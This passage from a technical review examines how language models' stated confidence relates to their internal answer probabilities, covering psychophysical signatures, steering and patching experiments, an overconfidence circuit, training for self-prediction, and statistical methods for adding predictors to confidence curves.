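A calculation with normal noise of standard deviation 1 shows where the folded X comes from. The table gives the average size of the decision value.

| Stimulus strength | Right answers | Wrong answers |
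|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 2.06 | 0.37 |

When the stimulus is strong, noise rarely pushes the decision value far onto the wrong side of zero, so errors have small decision values. The same formula gives the prediction for fixed strength. At a strength of 1, a decision value of size 0.5 gives a 73% chance of being right, and one of size 2 gives a 98% chance.

### Three visual tasks and one memory task

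In the contrast task, the model compared two patches of filtered noise, with new random patterns on every trial. The researchers swapped the response letters on half the trials so that a preference for one letter wouldn't look like a preference for one side. In the size task, the model chose the larger of two circles, whose positions shifted by up to 6 pixels. In the shape task, it judged whether a rounded square, whose size and position varied slightly, was more angular or more round.

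Kumaran and colleagues also tested the model's memory by asking it which of two cities had more people. They measured the strength of the evidence as the logarithm of the ratio between the two populations. This task had no varying images, so the variation came from differences in what the model had learned about each city.

They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 12B and the reasoning model Gemini Flash 3, though not every model did every task. For Gemini, they cut off the reasoning at 90% of its length and asked for an answer, because the logits become extreme once the model has written its conclusion. Accuracy at the cutoff did not differ significantly from accuracy after the full reasoning.

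In the table below, the odds ratio is the factor by which the odds of being right increase for each unit of answer-logit difference, among stimuli of similar strength. The slopes measure how the size of that difference changes with stimulus strength.

| Model | Task | Odds ratio | Slope, right answers | Slope, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Contrast | 62 | 8.08 | −1.11 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Size | 4.32 | 7.21 | −3.70 |
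| Gemma 3 12B | Contrast | 1.73 | 48.74 | Flat |
| Gemma 3 12B | Shape | 1.33 | 58.77 | −34.62 |
| Gemma 4 12B | Contrast | 2.02 | 58.51 | −12.80 |
| Gemma 4 12B | Shape | 1.23 | 150.94 | −34.55 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | Contrast | 1.41 | 13.84 | −19.10 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Cities | 1.36 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Cities | 1.13 | 0.68 | −0.59 |

The odds ratio of 62 was calculated from a published regression coefficient of 4.12. The numbers can't be compared between models, because each model's logits have their own scale, or between tasks, because the tasks measure strength in different units. The important results are that every odds ratio is above 1 and that the slopes have opposite signs, except in Gemma 3's contrast task. Qwen's shape judgements and Gemma 3's size judgements showed the same pattern, with odds ratios of 7.16 and 1.70.

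For the fixed-strength test, the researchers sorted the stimuli into four broad bins, so some differences in difficulty remained within each bin. Those differences probably don't explain the result. For Qwen's contrast judgements, stimulus strength alone predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.864, compared with 0.907 for the answer-logit difference and 0.926 for the two together. For Gemma 4's shape judgements, however, stimulus strength was the better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.908 against 0.815 for the answer-logit difference.

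Qwen and Gemma 4 showed strong response biases in the size task. When the two circles were equal, Qwen chose the lower one on only about 12.5% of trials. Gemma 4 was right just 50.9% of the time, and the researchers excluded that result because bias determined most of its answers. A fit without a bias term would count the resulting errors as noise.

The shape task tested each model's consistency more than its knowledge. Kumaran and colleagues set the boundary between angular and round at the point where the model switched from one answer to the other, so an answer counted as wrong when it was inconsistent with the model's usual boundary.

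In the city task, the population ratio predicted individual answers poorly, but the average answer-logit difference still followed it closely. Both models also showed the folded X. Qwen's 50,000 pairs came from only 5,000 cities, so each city appeared about 20 times on average. Because of this overlap, the evidence is less precise than 50,000 independent trials would provide, but the effects are large enough that the overlap is unlikely to reverse them.

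Varying the reliability of the images separately from their strength could show whether the answer-logit difference represents a probability or only raw evidence. If it represents a probability, answers with the same difference should be equally accurate however reliable the images are, whereas if it represents raw evidence, their accuracy should fall as the images become less reliable.

### Complex scenes

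The full pattern did not appear in tests with CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of several objects. The models judged whether two groups had equal numbers of objects, or whether an object of a certain kind was present. Kumaran and colleagues varied difficulty by blurring the images. The table shows how well blur alone predicted correctness, and how much adding the answer-logit difference improved the prediction.

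| Model and question | AUROC, blur alone | AUROC, with answer-logit difference | Slope, right answers | Slope, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, equal numbers | 0.666 | 0.726 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Gemini, equal numbers | 0.632 | 0.703 | 1.18 | −0.09 |
| Qwen, object present | 0.774 | 0.825 | 1.22 | 0.02 |
| Gemini, object present | 0.673 | 0.703 | 0.62 | 0.14 |

The answer-logit difference improved the prediction in all four cases. It still helped after the researchers accounted for features such as the number of objects and how crowded they were, in every case where they could estimate its effect. But on wrong answers, the difference did not clearly shrink as the images became sharper, and for Qwen's judgements of equal numbers it grew slightly.

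Because nobody knows how blur changes the evidence the model uses, this result doesn't prove that the answer-logit difference stopped working as a decision value. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the model may have used irrelevant information, ignored relevant information or combined the evidence in a non-Bayesian way.

They illustrate the effect of irrelevant information with a memory test. A model has to say which of two items appeared more often during an experiment, but it can't separate how often it saw them there from how familiar they already were. Its confidence could be reasonable given its overall sense of familiarity, yet fail to show the signatures if the experimenter measures the strength of the evidence only by how often the items appeared in the experiment.

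Another limitation of Qwen's results is that the difference between the slopes could come partly from how the model's logits behave for the words "yes" and "no". Qwen was so inclined to answer "yes" that the researchers analysed only questions whose correct answer was "yes", so every right answer was "yes" and every error was "no".

These signatures all concern answer logits, but an experimenter could use the same images to test stated confidence, c. If the answer-logit difference showed a folded X and c did not, the pattern would have been lost between the logits and c. If neither showed it, the experimenter would first need a better measure of the evidence.

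### Choosing a remedy

The right remedy depends on which quantity the experimenter can read and whether the task has a controllable stimulus.

| Symptom | Cause | Remedy | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated perceptual noise falls to its lower limit | Repeats of an item that the model gets right | Use different items at each strength | Calculation |
| Estimated noise is positive, but repeats never differ | The model gets some items wrong every time | Report it as variation between items | Calculation, and Kumaran and colleagues' design |
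| Predicted confidence is nearly 100% everywhere | The link function divides by very small noise | Use measured p as the input | Guggenmos's formula and simulations |
| Metacognitive noise is large, but repeated reports match | The fit lacks item features that affect confidence | Repeat trials and add the features | Guggenmos's discussion, and calculation |
| Likelihood keeps rising as the spread shrinks | A density is scoring repeated values | Score the probability of each rounded report | Calculation |
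| M-ratio is far above 1 under sampling | The later report detects unlucky draws | Use greedy answers | Calculation |
| M-ratio is close to 1 on open questions | The choice and the rating come from one score | Use an information measure | Cacioli's analysis |
| Confidence in errors does not fall with strength | The chosen strength may not match the evidence the model uses | Measure other features of the items, or use a simpler task | Kumaran and colleagues' CLEVR results |

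Varying the exemplars keeps the psychophysical models closest to their original form. The method also works with closed language models, since the experimenter can estimate variation between items from the answers alone. Servajean and Servajean did something similar with text, using thousands of different items. Their d' therefore reflects differences between sentences, and their M-ratios measure how much of that information reached the ratings. The method needs many items, and the irrelevant details must not favour one answer on average.

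For a factual question, the nearest equivalent to perceptual noise is variation across paraphrases. Suppose the log odds of answer A are normally distributed across wordings, with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The model then chooses A for about 89% of wordings, and the standard deviation can be used in place of perceptual noise. But paraphrases are harder to control than pixels, because a rewording may also make the question clearer, which changes the strength of the evidence. If the same kind of rewording shifts the log odds in the same direction on many questions, the fit should include that shift as an effect of wording.

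When token probabilities are available, using measured p as the input simplifies the fit by removing the need to estimate perceptual noise. This is the best choice for studying how p becomes stated confidence c. Missing item features can still look like noise, and the fit must still treat repeated values such as 95 as rounded reports.

Information measures don't model the observer, so they avoid the problem and are suitable for open questions. Servajean and Servajean allow meta-d' on such questions if one relabels the answers as "correct" and "incorrect", but warn that its assumptions may not hold. Cacioli's data support a stricter rule, because the M-ratios calculated this way had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the z-ROC slopes, which reflect how unequal the spreads of log-probability are for right and wrong answers, not how well a model monitors itself.

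Finite samples make confidence look informative even when it isn't, so Cacioli shuffled the confidence scores 2,000 times and subtracted the amount of information that appeared by chance. After this correction, on trivia questions at a temperature of 1, the share of uncertainty about correctness that log-probabilities removed ranged from 15% for Gemma-2 to 30% for Llama-3-Base. Ranking the four models by this share gave the same order as ranking them by how much accuracy they gained when they kept only their more confident answers, but such a match would happen by chance one time in 24.

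Information measures also depend on accurate correctness labels. Cacioli's original scoring software marked 53% of one model's correct answers as wrong, and 26% of another's. After a correction, Mistral's score fell from 0.328 to 0.206, and the model dropped from first place to third. About 18% of the answers that the corrected software still marks as wrong are correct.

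## What stated confidence draws on besides the answer's probability

The response curves above relate stated confidence (c) to internal probability (p) alone, so any other influence on c looks like random scatter. To find out how much these other influences matter, researchers have read and altered models' activations while the models report their confidence, and trained models to predict their own accuracy.

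### How little log-probability explains

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, Gemma 3 27B answered trivia questions. It then received each question again with its own answer and chose one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The researchers converted each class to its midpoint, such as 0.85 for "Highly likely", and used linear regressions to predict these values.

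| Predictor of stated confidence | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Mean log-probability of the answer's tokens | 8.4% |
| Log-probability of the least likely token | 10.1% |
| Six summaries of the log-probabilities together | 10.0% |
| Gemma's own report in an earlier prompt | 40% |
| Six summaries plus activations just after the answer | about 48% |

In the fourth row, Gemma's two reports on the same answers correlated at only 0.63. Gemma used greedy decoding, so some of the variance must come from the wording of the prompt. If both reports are equally affected, a predictor that ignores the prompt can explain at most 63% of the variance in either. Mean log-probability would still account for only about 13% of what such a predictor could explain.

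Log-probability still predicted accuracy well, with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for stated confidence. As in the four-group example, two signals can predict errors about equally well while sharing little variance.

The result shows that Gemma's reports don't simply restate the log-probability of the words it wrote. The reports could still be closely linked to p, because log-probability is an imperfect measure of p when an answer can be worded in several ways, as in the Jefferson example. The regressions did not include sample agreement or semantic entropy, and they assumed a linear relationship with log-probability instead of log odds.

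Exactly how much the activations contribute is also uncertain. In a separate regression, activations at the same position explained about 75% of the variance, perhaps because the researchers chose a more suitable penalty on large weights. Activations are bound to predict the report to some extent, since the model computes the report from them. How early in the prompt they begin to predict it is more informative.

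### An evaluation made before anyone asks

A language model processes each token in a series of layers (62 in Gemma), using only information from that token and earlier ones. The line break right after the answer comes before the request for a confidence rating, so any information there about the later rating must come from an evaluation that Gemma makes without being asked.

To test whether the report depends on this information, the researchers used activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations and measures how the output changes. They built the vector by subtracting the average activations for 25 answers rated "No chance" from those for 25 answers rated "Almost certain". All 50 answers were correct, so the vector couldn't simply represent the difference between right and wrong. Adding the vector at the line break raised Gemma's confidence, and subtracting the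 vector lowered it. This effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the colon just before the report had the strongest effect in layers 30 to 35, and steering at the token right after the line break had no effect.

Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. The researchers first replaced the answer's tokens with an average over other answers, which lowered Gemma's confidence to the bottom class. They then restored the original activations at a single position. Restoring the line break in layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none. In another test, they moved line-break activations between questions. Activations from a low-confidence question lowered the model's stated confidence on a high-confidence question, and the reverse swap raised confidence.

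They also blocked the final colon from drawing directly on the question and answer. This changed about 10% of reports, no more than blocking an unimportant token did. With a shorter prompt, blocking the colon from drawing on the line break changed about 21% of reports.

These experiments make it unlikely that Gemma computes its confidence from scratch when asked. Some effects were modest, which suggests that the line break is only one of several routes through which the model's evaluation of its answer affects its stated confidence. Similar experiments with Qwen 2.5 7B, and with Gemma on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, also suggested that the line break is one of these routes.

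It is less clear what the evaluation contains. It could include information about the probabilities of the answer's tokens after the first. Steering at the token just before the answer had no effect, and the researchers take this as evidence that confidence doesn't come from the signals that produced the answer. But the model generates only the answer's first token from that position, and steering at the answer's last token did change the reports.

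### Reports that predict commitment

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* uses a better measure of internal probability for its main tests, the chosen option's share of the probability after temperature scaling. Four models without reasoning answered 2,000 factual questions with four options and 500 science questions with ten. They then rated their confidence in a prompt that did not mention abstaining, and in a separate prompt decided whether to give the answer to a user or abstain.

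Across the eight combinations of model and test, confidence stated on a ten-class scale predicted the later decision better than it predicted correctness, by a median of 0.13 in AUROC. For option probability, the median difference was 0.02. The study also included four reasoning models, numerical ratings and a second abstention prompt. Over all 46 combinations, stated confidence had an average advantage of 0.16 in predicting the decision.

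This advantage alone doesn't show that c contains anything besides p. In the earlier example, the model's stated confidence always equals p, which is 0.6 on half the questions and 0.9 on the other half. That confidence predicts correctness with an AUROC of 0.70. If the model abstains whenever its confidence is below 0.75, the same confidence predicts abstention with an AUROC of 1. The gap is 0.30, even though c and p are identical.

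The study therefore used a linear regression to remove from c everything that option probability could predict, and tested what was left. It then swapped the two variables and repeated the test.

| Signal | Median AUROC for correctness | Median AUROC for abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, without the part shared with option probability | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Option probability, without the part shared with stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.63 |

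The remainder in the first row predicted abstention but not correctness. Random noise would predict neither, so stated confidence must have an input besides p that also affects the decision to abstain.

The study interprets this input as readiness to commit to an answer. It could also be a second, less accurate judgement of whether the answer is right. The confidence prompt and the abstention prompt both showed the model its earlier answer, whereas option probability came from the prompt that produced the answer. The main abstention prompt also told the model to abstain unless it saw a clearly correct option, which is close to asking for its confidence again. The pattern remained when this instruction was removed, but the model was still judging the same displayed answer under both prompts.

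Activations in Gemma 4 31B showed the same contrast. Just after the answer, before any mention of abstaining, a linear probe predicted whether the model would later abstain, with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66, and the two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular. At the end of the question, before the options and the answer, the AUROCs were 0.68 for abstention and 0.53 for correctness. Part of the difference is expected because the decision to abstain is the model's own output, while correctness depends on facts outside the model.

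The steering experiment in Gemma 4 provides causal evidence that the internal signals for stated confidence and option probability can each influence whether the model abstains. It used the direction that separated high from low stated confidence, after removing the component shared with the corresponding direction for option probability. Steering towards low confidence made the model abstain more often, while steering towards high confidence had less effect, perhaps because the model abstained on only about 15% of questions without steering. Steering along the direction specific to option probability also changed its decisions. In Gemma 3, the original two directions were too similar to separate in this way.

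### A circuit for high confidence

A circuit is a set of components in a model, and the connections between them, that together produce a particular behaviour. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) searched for the circuit that makes models too confident in wrong answers. They tested the 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. Each model answered a question, then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99.

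For each wrong answer, the researchers replaced the model's answer with the correct one and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. They measured how strongly the model leaned towards high confidence as the average logit of six high numbers minus the average logit of six low ones. They searched for the circuit using only questions on which this measure fell sharply after the replacement, meaning that the model leaned much more towards high confidence for its own wrong answer than for the correct one.

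They then estimated each connection's contribution from how much its signal changed and how strongly the leaning depended on it. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the leaning towards high confidence. The most important components were mainly in the middle and later layers and were largely the same across different sets of questions.

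Another test with Qwen suggests that the circuit does not detect whether an answer is true. In one example, the model had called a politician an architect, and the researchers tried four replacements.

| Replacement for the model's answer | Example | Average change in leaning |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | Politician | −8.50 |
| Another name for the true answer | Political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | Priest | −7.71 |
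| Unrelated phrase of similar length | Board game | −8.68 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the circuit makes the model confident in whatever it said, true or not. However, a model's own answer is usually also the one it finds most probable. The replacements probably all had a lower p, so a response curve would also predict lower confidence. It would not predict that "board game" and "politician" lower confidence by nearly the same amount, unless both are already so improbable that the difference in p no longer matters. Measuring p for each replacement would test this.

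The circuit also accounts for only some of the confidence reports. On questions where the true answer raised confidence, the ten most important components were entirely different.

Steering ten components of the circuit reduced Llama's ECE on one set of trivia questions from 0.570 to 0.020. When a model's confidence is far above its accuracy, lowering every report can reduce ECE even if the reports become no better at separating right from wrong answers. Slightly weaker steering gave a higher ECE of 0.063 but a better Brier score (0.146 instead of 0.161), which suggests that the stronger setting lost some discrimination. Platt scaling of the reported numbers gave a lower ECE than the best steering in all four comparisons, with an ECE of 0.008 on these questions.

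A circuit that raises confidence on every question would increase the response curve's intercept, a, and the curve would not need a second predictor. Zhao and colleagues did not measure p, so we can't tell from their results whether the circuit changes the intercept, the slope or both.

### What training adds

A model may fail to report information that it could be trained to use. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability that the original model assigned to the correct option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions came from categories left out of training.

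Before training, the confidence numbers the models wrote had an average correlation of 0.04 with accuracy. After training, the output of a linear probe had a correlation of 0.73. Some of this rise may come from the change in how confidence was measured rather than from training.

The researchers also compared the trained confidence with output consistency, which doesn't depend on whether the favoured option is right. The results for Qwen3.5-9B show two patterns.

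| Training and test subject | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with output consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

The trained model was often confident when it strongly favoured a wrong option on medical questions, but on arithmetic questions it had learned to predict low accuracy in such cases. Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how similar the test questions were to the training questions. The held-out arithmetic questions were very similar, whereas the held-out medical questions came from separate specialties such as ophthalmology.

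Tests across subjects supported this explanation. Models trained on arithmetic made predictions that were closer to accuracy on arithmetic, but closer to output consistency on science and medicine. Questions farther from the training data also tended to get predictions that were closer to output consistency than to accuracy (r = 0.49).

These results partly support using response curves. When a model gives its most probable answer, output consistency generally rises with p, and when there are only two options, each determines the other. Trained confidence therefore depends largely on something close to p when questions are unlike the training data. On questions close to the training data, it also draws on what the model has learned about its performance on similar questions, so topic would be a useful second predictor.

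The experiment shows what a model can learn to predict, but not what it would write. After the probe was added and the models were retrained, they could no longer answer questions, and the prediction was about the question as a whole rather than a particular answer. The experiment also gives little reason to think that such training teaches models to recognise confident mistakes on unfamiliar topics.

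*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* uses agreement among a model's answers to the same question to train the confidence it states in writing. Even if this training succeeded completely, the model would still report high confidence in any mistake it makes consistently.

Training on one way of expressing confidence may not improve another. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving metacognition and uncertainty communication in language models*, trained models either to rate their confidence in one answer or to say which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. Each kind of training improved performance on its own task, including in new subjects, but not on the other. Training on both gave broader gains. If training on one task had improved an internal estimate that both tasks use, we would expect some improvement on the other. The lack of transfer suggests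 that the training mainly changed how the models turned internal information into a particular kind of response.

### Reasoning as a source of confidence

A reasoning model can also base its confidence on the text it wrote before answering. *Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) found that a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 gave more informative confidence reports after reasoning at length, even on simple factual questions. A separate model that saw only this reasoning could reconstruct similar confidence values.

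The chain therefore contains enough information to predict much of the model's stated confidence. For example, a reader could see that the model switched repeatedly among three answers. The model may not use the same clues, though, since the chain and the stated confidence could both reflect an earlier internal state. To test whether the text itself matters, an experimenter could remove the rejected answers from the chain, keep the final answer, and ask the model for its confidence again.

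*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* found evidence in the reasoning model Magistral Small that fits the idea that confidence builds up along the chain of thought. The model's activations predicted its stated confidence better as the reasoning progressed, and best at the last token of the reasoning. Replacing the activations at the line break after the answer with an average had no effect in this model, perhaps because the model could use its reasoning directly when stating its confidence.

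Reasoning also makes option probability a poorer measure of p. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, stated confidence predicted correctness better than option probability in four of the seven combinations of reasoning model and test where both were available. On one set of difficult questions, option probabilities read 95% of the way through the reasoning chain had an AUROC of only about 0.52. Reading them at the end raised the AUROC to 0.58, but by then the model had usually settled on an answer. For these models, agreement among answers from separate reasoning chains is a better measure of p.

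### Adding a second predictor to the curve

To include another influence, one can extend the log-odds curve:

logit(c) = a + b · logit(p) + g · u + scatter

Here u is the second predictor, measured in standard deviations from its average, and g is its effect on the log odds of stated confidence. The studies above suggest several candidates for u.

| Possible influence | Measure of u | Main risk |
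|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with the topic | Accuracy on other questions about the topic | Topics may also differ in how well p is measured |
| The reasoning chain | Confidence inferred by another model from the chain | The reader may use its own knowledge of the answer |
| Readiness to commit | A separate decision to keep or withdraw the answer | It may be a second confidence report |
| An internal evaluation | Output of a probe trained on other questions | It may predict c without revealing why |

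Suppose a = 1.5, b = 0.4 and g = 0.5. The same p then leads to quite different reports.

| p | c when u = −1 | c when u = 0 | c when u = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Raising u by one standard deviation has the same effect as raising the log odds of p by 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25, which is about the change from p = 0.72 to p = 0.90.

To measure how much u adds, one fits the curve with and without it and compares the explained variance. In an invented example, logit(c) has a correlation of 0.30 with logit(p) and 0.50 with u, and the two predictors have a correlation of 0.20 with each other. The variance explained is

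R² = (0.30² + 0.50² − 2 · 0.30 · 0.50 · 0.20) / (1 − 0.20²) = 0.29

Alone, p explains 0.30² = 9% of the variance. Adding u therefore explains another 20%, while adding p to a curve that already contains u explains only another 4%.

For real reports, one should compare the likelihoods of the rounded values on held-out questions, using the model-comparison methods described earlier. The curve for p should be flexible enough to fit any bends, since u could otherwise appear to improve the fit only because the curve was poorly chosen. One can also repeatedly shuffle u among questions with similar p and refit the curve each time. If the shuffled values improve the fit about as much as the real ones, there is no evidence that u adds anything. Detecting small effects requires many questions. If p explains 9% of the variance and u adds one percentage point, an experiment needs about 700 independent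 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the effect of u at the 5% level.

Error in p is a more serious problem. As described earlier, it can make a variable related to p seem to influence c, and this happens even in a very large dataset. Suppose stated confidence depends only on p, with b = 0.4. The true log odds of p have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with u. Estimating p from repeated samples, with the same sampling errors as in the earlier example, gives these results:

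| Measurement of p | Fitted b | Fitted g |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 100 samples | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| Ten samples | 0.22 | 0.09 |

With ten samples, the fit attributes an effect to u that u doesn't have. Testing on held-out questions won't reveal this mistake, because u does improve the predictions. The experimenter can take more samples or add a second measure of p to the fit. If g shrinks towards zero as the measurement of p improves, u was probably a proxy for p.

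The activations in Gemma 3 explained far more than log-probability did. Here too, some of the advantage could come from tracking the probability of an answer's meaning more closely than log-probability, which measures only the exact wording. Adding sample agreement to the regression would show how much of the advantage remains.

If u passes these tests, a second regression is needed to check whether its effect makes stated confidence more accurate, with correctness as the outcome and logit(p) and u as predictors. Suppose the model states 95% when u = 1 and 87% when u = −1, with p = 0.90 in both cases. If it is right 90% of the time in both groups, u only biases stated confidence, and a user would do better to ignore the difference. If it is right 95% of the time when u = 1 and 87% when u = −1, the difference gives the user information that p lacks. The part of stated confidence that predicted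 abstention but not correctness is closer to the case where u only biases stated confidence.
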